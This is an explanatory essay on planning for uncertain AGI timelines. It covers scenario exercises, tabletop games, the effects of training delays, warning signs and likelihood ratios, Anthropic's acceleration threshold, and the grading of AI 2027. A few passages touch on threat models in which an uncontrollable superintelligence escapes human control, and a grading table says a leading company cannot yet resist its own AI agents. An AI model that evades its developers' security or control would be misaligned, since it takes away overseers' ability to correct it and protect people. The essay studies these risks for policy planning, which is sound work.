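In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AI. Planners can turn forecasts of AGI in 2030 and 2050 into two scenarios and test the same policy in each, instead of picking one date and finding the best policy for it.

Some policies are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a completely different technology. In each case, a government needs officials who understand AI, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for talking to other countries. Other policies depend on when AGI arrives. Strict safety requirements in the near future make most sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues ask decision-makers to state these assumptions openly, so that they know which policies to reconsider when the evidence changes.

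They also match the timing of each policy to its purpose:

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if nobody can buy the model yet |
| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs or wages appear, using systems built beforehand |
| Support for research and skills | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |

In the second row, governments can wait before paying for retraining, but they need to start preparing now, because setting up the programmes and finding the money takes years of legislation. A finance ministry could stage the work as the water company does, by getting the law passed now and spending most of the money only if workers lose their jobs.

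The third row is less convincing. Training a new generation of researchers takes many years, so it is useful mainly if AGI is far away. Sarma and colleagues say that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines are right.

### Why not plan for the worst?

If being unprepared costs far more than preparing for nothing, it seems sensible to assume that AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this. Almost any safety measure looks cheap beside a catastrophe, so the argument can justify almost any amount of spending. The money also has other uses. Suppose each pound the water company spends now would otherwise have saved it £1.50 by preventing burst pipes. Preparing then effectively costs £15 million, and the first stage £4.5 million. If the other costs stay the same, preparing is the best option only when the chance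 of fast progress is above 42%, rather than above 28%.

Rules that come too early also do harm. Start-ups may not be able to afford the lawyers that large companies use to deal with them. Rules against open models could leave a few big companies in control of the technology, and badly written rules could stop people using AI to defend computer systems. These harms are easier to overlook than a disaster that a government failed to prevent, because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

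There is also more than one worst case. An AI that escapes human control, mass unemployment, and a dictator who controls the best AI each require different preparations. A government that devotes all its resources to one of these may neglect the others, as well as more ordinary problems that are more likely than any of them.

The AI safety community faced this choice in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* model, thought that without a slowdown the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Jurkovic argued that most non-technical people in the field were working on plans that were unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and wanted them to press AI companies or the state of California for a pause or a sharp slowdown instead. Jurkovic thought lobbying the federal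 government seemed worthwhile only if a much worse AI incident happened first.

If early 2028 is the median, though, there is an even chance that superintelligence comes later, possibly much later. Work that takes three years could be very valuable then. Jurkovic's advice can still be right if the next year offers unusually good opportunities to reduce the risk, or if too few people are working on short-term plans. But it would be a mistake for everyone to follow it. A field of several thousand people can divide its efforts between early and late dates, which a single person can't easily do.

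### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

Governments have started to run exercises of this kind. On 26 March 2025 about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry, spent a day in Ottawa discussing five scenarios for 2030. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, organised it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the scenarios and the response suggested for each:

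| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today's, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their part in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
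| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | At least one uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is little evidence of how likely superintelligence is, because the organisers chose scenarios to show neglected risks, and three of the five included superintelligence from the start.

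The scenarios are more informative about conflicts between policies. Promoting adoption is a good response to a stall, but it could make the second scenario worse, where the danger comes from people handing too many decisions to AI. The recommendations therefore include both encouraging people to use reliable AI and identifying areas, such as launching nuclear missiles, where governments may need to limit it. Someone who planned only for a stall could easily have missed the possible need for limits.

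The table lists a separate response for each scenario, but a government has to choose policies before it knows which scenario it is in. It would therefore be useful to test each response against all five scenarios. For example, stronger cyber defences would help in most of them, while a treaty against superintelligence would achieve little if AI stalled.

### Writing the policy into the story

Planners can also use scenarios to test a single proposal. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), an article from the AI Futures Project, suggests trying to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The project thinks many AI policies fail this test, and that seeing where they fail can help people improve them.

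A scenario can test a rule that companies must stop training any AI that can carry out a serious cyberattack. It might begin in March 2028, when a company's engineers notice that an unfinished model has this ability. The writer has to decide who tells the government and whether the law protects that person. Then an official has to confirm the result, but the agency's testers have access only to models already on sale. By the time they get into the building, the company has used the model for two months and a rival has a similar one. The rule's supporters now know that they need to add protection for whistleblowers and access to unreleased models, though the rule may still be a good one.

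A skilled writer can also make a bad policy succeed in a scenario by having the other actors react conveniently. It helps to have someone else, preferably an opponent of the policy, write what the companies and foreign governments do.

### Tabletop games

In a tabletop game, each player decides for one company or country, so a planner doesn't control how rivals respond. In Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, players act as countries such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. After running 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that racing tended to make the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and the security of AI systems against theft and sabotage was often crucial.

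Some of what players learn from a scenario game comes from its rules. If the designers make it easy to steal a model, players will learn that security matters. The AI Futures Project's earlier games helped shape *AI 2027*, so a later game that uses the same assumptions and ends the same way is not independent evidence for the scenario.

The results also depend on who plays and who runs the game. One player found a game of an hour and a half about as instructive as an AI Futures Project game that took more than six hours. In both, the person running the game had to make quick rulings on players' moves, and the player wished for a more faithful simulation. After another AI game, a participant thought China could have acted more boldly and wanted to play again to see whether it could win. Playing the same game several times with different people is therefore better than playing one long game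 and treating its ending as a finding.

A single game can still expose a gap in a plan. If nobody playing the government knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre, someone can check whether anyone in the real government knows. Players can also discover that a plan relies on an unwritten assumption, such as an ally sharing its intelligence. An option that works in game after game against determined opponents is worth studying further.

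But games can't supply probabilities. If eight games out of ten end in war, that doesn't mean a real war is 80% likely, because the designers chose to start the game in a crisis and the players risk nothing by escalating. Games can't supply dates either, since the person running the game decides how fast AI improves.

Role-play exercises may help predict how people will behave, but not well enough to rely on. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a test using six real conflicts whose outcomes were known. Groups who acted out the conflicts predicted the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for experts in game theory and 28% for people using only their judgement. More than a third of the role-players' predictions were still wrong, and none of the conflicts depended on a technology that didn't exist yet. Nobody has been able to check whether a civil servant playing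 the Chinese government in 2028 does what that government would do.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

There is surprisingly little good evidence on whether scenarios improve planning, given how many organisations use them. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning made students less likely to change their choice when a problem was reworded, and that it improved the quality of their decisions. But these were classroom exercises, so nobody could see whether the decisions would have worked out.

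Studies of real companies are harder to interpret. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis studied British water companies and IT consultancies and found only mixed, tentative links between scenario planning and performance. Even a strong link wouldn't have shown that scenario planning improved performance, because well-run companies may do more planning of every kind. Many other studies only ask participants whether the exercise was useful, and people who have spent two days in a workshop may say yes partly to justify the time.

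In Tetlock's experiments with political experts, scenario exercises made the best forecasters worse, which seems to contradict the student results. Both results may be right, because scenarios make people less sure of what they believed before. This helps an overconfident manager who has considered only one future, but it can make a careful forecaster less accurate if they had already given unlikely futures about the right weight. An organisation should therefore get its probabilities before the workshop, preferably from people who won't attend, and use the workshop to improve its plans. To check whether the plans improved, it could ask an outsider to look for weaknesses in the old and new versions without saying which is which.

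### What difference does a delay make?

A quantitative model can help planners test what a policy would change. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

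The AI Futures Project ran its model with and without the delay to Anthropic's training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. The effect was small because Anthropic's staff and their existing AI could keep looking for better methods during the delay.

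Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how much each would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI if it applied to every improvement throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

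| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A waiting period delays progress more than once because each new model arrives late and researchers then have to wait before using it to help build the next one. But the effect is limited because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

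These estimates are useful for checking whether a policy can achieve its aim. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed wait would not add that much time. They estimate that a 60-day wait would produce 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

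The difference between the dates in two runs of a forecasting model can be more reliable than either date. If the model puts superintelligence a year too early both with and without a waiting period, the error may cancel out. But an error about how much better the new AI is at research than the old one wouldn't cancel, because the whole effect of the waiting period depends on that difference. In November, AI seemed to be speeding up research at Anthropic more than the project's forecasting model had predicted. The two sets of estimates also come from the same forecasting model, so their similarity isn't evidence that the model is right.

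The two-to-three-day figure also doesn't show that the six-week delay was pointless. It measures when dangerous AI arrives, while Anthropic wanted the time to make its next model safer and harder to steal. Six weeks could be long enough to fix a serious security problem. The model behind the figure also can't show whether other companies will copy the decision, which is a large part of Amodei's case for acting first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that job candidates who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice put pressure on its competitors to adopt it. Lifland wants much more than a six-week delay, including an immediate pause in AI research and development and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. A better estimate of the delay's effect wouldn't settle that disagreement, which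 is mostly about China and how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true or stop it from coming true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry planned its technology around that rate, and every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

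Forecasts of rapid AI progress could work in the same way by attracting money and talented people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone has a 70% chance by 2030 if investors pay for more data centres and a 30% chance if they don't, and that they will pay only if forecasters put the chance above 50%. A published forecast of either 70% or 30% would then be correct, because it would determine whether investors pay. Forecasters therefore couldn't choose between the two numbers by aiming for good calibration.

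A warning can also help prevent or delay what it predicts. *AI 2027* described a disaster that its authors wanted to prevent. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more open about their work. If governments agree to this because they believe the project's forecasts, the forecasts will have helped delay the superintelligence they predicted.

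In some cases no single forecast can be right. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 60% if the government does nothing and 30% if it acts, and it will act only if the published forecast is above 50%. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the government acts and the chance falls to 30%. If the forecaster publishes 30%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 60%.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers, with the condition for each. But only one condition will come about, so nobody can check the other number against what happened.

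## Choosing warning signs and tracking them

Waiting for more information, as in the water company's staged replacement, works only if the planner notices in time that progress is fast. Planners therefore decide in advance which observations, called warning signs, would lead them to revise a forecast or change a plan.

### Likelihood ratios

A sign is useful if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. We can measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the sign in one scenario divided by the probability of seeing it in the other.

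Suppose the water company gives fast progress a 25% chance (all numbers here are invented). In June 2027, it hires security testers to see whether the newest AI can break into a copy of its control system unaided. The company puts the probability of a break-in at 60% if progress is fast and 20% if progress is slow, so a break-in would have a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3 in favor of fast progress.

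A 25% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 3. If the AI breaks in, the company multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

1/3 × 3 = 1.

These are even odds, so the chance of fast progress is now 50%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 futures, 25 are fast and 75 are slow. The AI breaks in during 15 of the fast ones and 15 of the slow ones, so half of the 30 futures with a break-in are fast.

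If the AI fails, the ratio is 40/80 = 0.5, the odds fall to 1 to 6, and the chance drops to about 14%. The company should work out both results before the test, while it has no reason to explain either away.

Even a sign this informative can be a poor reason to wait, and here the company would do better to replace the software now. The AI fails the test in 10 of the 25 fast futures, so the company gets no warning in those. With the costs used earlier and a 25% chance of fast progress, staging is cheaper than preparing only if the company would get enough warning in at least 96% of fast futures. Four independent signs of the same quality could achieve that, since at least one would appear in 97% of fast futures. But at least one would also appear in 59% of slow futures, so the company would often pay for a rushed replacement it didn't need.

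Signs are also rarely independent. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the company's estimate from 25% to 75%. If the second sign is another newspaper's report of the first, the estimate should stay at the 50% it reached after the first sign.

### Signs that appear in every scenario

Suppose someone treats a new record on a coding benchmark within six months as a sign of fast progress. Suppose also that such a record is 99% likely if progress is fast and 95% likely if it is slow. After seeing a record, someone who gave fast progress a 25% chance should raise that to only 26%. If the two probabilities were equal, the record shouldn't change their estimate at all.

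News about AI is full of such events. Someone who moves their forecast a little earlier after each one can become very confident without learning anything. But the absence of an expected sign can be informative. If six months passed without a record, the 25% estimate should fall to about 6%.

Investment calls for caution as a warning sign because investors who are wrong about AI will spend just as much as those who are right, until they find out. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, but they rated how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts dates. A sudden fall in spending would help distinguish between the scenarios more than another rise would.

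### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues argue in their RAND review that governments should agree on concrete triggers for reconsidering their plans. For example, they say the assumptions behind long timelines would need revising if AI could complete multiweek software projects alone or had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

The example about software projects needs a success rate and a date. METR's November tests gave the best models a 50% time horizon of about one working week. A two-week horizon is one doubling away. An 80% horizon may be a quarter or a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, which adds two or four doublings. Counting from 20 November 2026, AI would reach two weeks on these dates:

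| Success rate | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 80%, if that horizon is a quarter as long | 3 | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| 80%, if it is a sixteenth as long | 5 | May 2028 | October 2029 |

AI reaches the milestone in every column, so reaching it eventually is little evidence of how fast progress is. At 50% success, even the dates are only three months apart. "Two-week projects at 80% success by the end of 2027" is a better warning sign, at least if the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

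METR can test this on public models, usually within weeks or months of their release. But Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Timing a three-week task properly requires paying a skilled person to work on it for three weeks. Companies can test their models before release, and outsiders will learn the results later, if at all.

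The share of AI research that AI has automated is even harder to measure, because it depends on what people count. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. Neither company was close to replacing its researchers. If a government had adopted "more than half" as its trigger, officials could argue for months about whether AI had passed it.

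Only the companies have the best evidence, such as records of code changes and internal measures of productivity. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share it with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. They also point out that more automation might only keep progress at its present pace as new ideas get harder to find. In that case, more automation would appear in slow scenarios too, and its likelihood ratio as a warning sign would be lower than it seems.

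There may be little time to act after this sign appears. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Governments can activate existing emergency powers within six months, but they can seldom pass a law creating such powers that quickly.

To check whether a warning sign would come early enough, a planner can add the delay before the sign becomes public to the time the response takes. If outsiders learn of a dangerous ability four months after it appears, and a rushed software replacement takes 12 months, the ability has to appear at least 16 months before it is used in attacks. Sarma and colleagues consider annual reviews too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, and want forecasters to follow several imperfect indicators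 continuously.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has written a warning sign of this kind into its own rules. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company promises to consider one threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers for at most five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

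- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

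Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

It makes sense to watch the pace of progress because ordinary tests are reaching their limits. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's findings. The word "expects" also allows the company to act before the acceleration shows up in finished models. But Anthropic decides what it expects and what is plausible, and it holds most of the data.

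The events of 2026 show how that worked in practice:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Last day that Anthropic's August risk report covers |
| August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts acceleration below 2x |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
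| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its new model Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expects to build |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The 1.97x that METR had calculated from the private report was so close to the threshold that a difference far smaller than the error in any of the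 estimates could change the answer.

METR published this view 113 days after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was progressing at double speed, it made more than seven months of normal progress in that time. People using public evidence were further behind. In May, Todd still thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, though METR later dated the faster progress from October 2025.

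By early November, people were interpreting the same threshold differently. Cotra concluded from METR's reports that Anthropic had crossed it, four days before Anthropic told investors that it had. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. An outsider who had chosen "Anthropic declares the threshold met" as a warning sign would have had to read the second amendment to a share prospectus to find the declaration. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

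A sign that depends on private data is therefore more informative when it appears than when it doesn't. Anthropic's declaration is some evidence of fast progress, but its earlier silence was very weak evidence of slow progress. Even the company's own measures can give conflicting results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal model that was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress. On a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, the same model scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

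Outside reviewers can help, but the policy requires a full external review only if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic misses a crossing, the policy therefore doesn't guarantee access to the outsiders best placed to notice it. METR's review of the August report went beyond that minimum. In May, METR had also caught Anthropic counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", the sort of mistake that outsiders can't find in a summary.

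A company can also change its threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition of this one among the changes since the previous report. Some changes are improvements. METR had objected that Anthropic's earlier argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which the current wording covers. But Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he wants them to honour it anyway. Planners who rely on a company's threshold should keep a dated copy of its wording.

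It is also unclear how much crossing the threshold changes. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security research. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone. When it told investors that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". A planner should decide how to respond to a warning sign before it appears.

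One improvement would be for companies to let an evaluator answer a fixed question every quarter, such as whether progress over the past six months was more than twice the baseline, and publish the answer with a range. This would protect most trade secrets. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions.

### Grading AI 2027

A detailed scenario makes dozens of dated predictions, so people can also use it to track real progress. The AI Futures Project does this with *AI 2027*. After some months, it checks whether events are roughly following the scenario and estimates how fast they are moving compared with it. If the world takes 12 months to get as far as the scenario did in nine, the pace is 75%. The project then adjusts its forecasts accordingly.

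The February 2026 grading, which covered predictions for 2025, gave an overall pace of about 65%, and the August one gave 70–90%. The results varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Prediction in the story | Project's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fast growth at the leading company | Ahead of the story (February) |
| American competition | Leader 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Leader 0–2 months ahead (February) |
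| Coding | AI automates much of it in early 2026 | Very accurate (August) |
| AI's speed-up of research | 50% faster algorithmic progress by early 2026 | Far behind (August) |
| Chinese policy | China merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | Apparently hasn't happened (August) |
| Chinese models | About six months behind the best American ones | Roughly right, at about four months on one index (August) |
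| Security | Leading company can resist criminal gangs and rogue insiders | Probably not, because it can't yet resist its own AI agents (August) |
| Public attention | Rising concern in an opinion survey | The largest error, with no rise in the survey (August) |

The result for the research speed-up was poor partly because the team misjudged the starting point. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR hadn't yet published its experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. The team later decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that the true speed-up only reached that level by the end of the year. Measured from the original estimate, the real progress during 2025 looked like almost none.

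The time horizon that the story implies is also uncertain. For the end of 2026, the project's old model put the story's 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, while its new model put the time horizon at about a year. The two figures are four doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR's November results were behind both.

The team changed the questions between gradings. In August it removed old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and it didn't grade the computing budget of the largest Chinese company because it had too little data. It also split one estimate of the research speed-up into separate figures for public and internal AI. These changes are reasonable, but they make it hard to compare 65% with 70–90%. For example, if five measures have paces of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the average is 70%. Dropping the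 two slowest raises the average to 80% without any change in actual progress.

Authors who grade their own predictions also have to interpret unclear results. In February the team judged that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track with their forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their precautions. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing them. Another reader asked why the team had marked predictions about the fictional Agent-1 as mostly correct when a project graph suggested Agent-1 had a much longer time horizon than any real AI.

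The miss on public attention shows how hard it is even for honest people to grade their own forecasts fairly. The team wondered afterwards whether it had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. It may have, but people seldom question a measure that has just proved them right. The team did publish the miss and call it its largest. It also admitted that the story's section on mid-2026 had gone less well than the one before it, and that its members aren't experts on China. The grades would still be more convincing if they came from people who had no part in the story and who used a list of questions fixed on publication day.

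Combining everything into one speed can also hide a delay in something an event depends on. Suppose an event in the story happens after 20 months and needs both money and AI that is skilled at research. If money is arriving at 120% of the story's pace and research skill at 40%, the average pace is 80%, which puts the event at 25 months. But the AI won't have the skill until month 50. A single speed also can't include China's failure to merge its companies' research, because something that hasn't happened has no pace. A government that used *AI 2027* to prepare for a race with China would care more about that missed prediction than about the average.

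Even if all of *AI 2027*'s early predictions came true, that would not show that the world was heading for its ending, because other scenarios make many of the same predictions for the early years. Coding agents became routine in 2026, as they do in *AI 2027*, but they also become routine in the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, so their spread is little evidence for one scenario over the other. The AI Futures Project itself guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell with much confidence whether AI would take off in 2027.

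A planner can learn more by comparing *AI 2027* with a slow scenario and noting where their predictions differ. In *AI 2027*, AI can triple the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. In a slow scenario that starts the same month, the next models are much larger but hardly any better than the old ones. The first independent tests of those models would be a much better warning sign than more news about coding agents.
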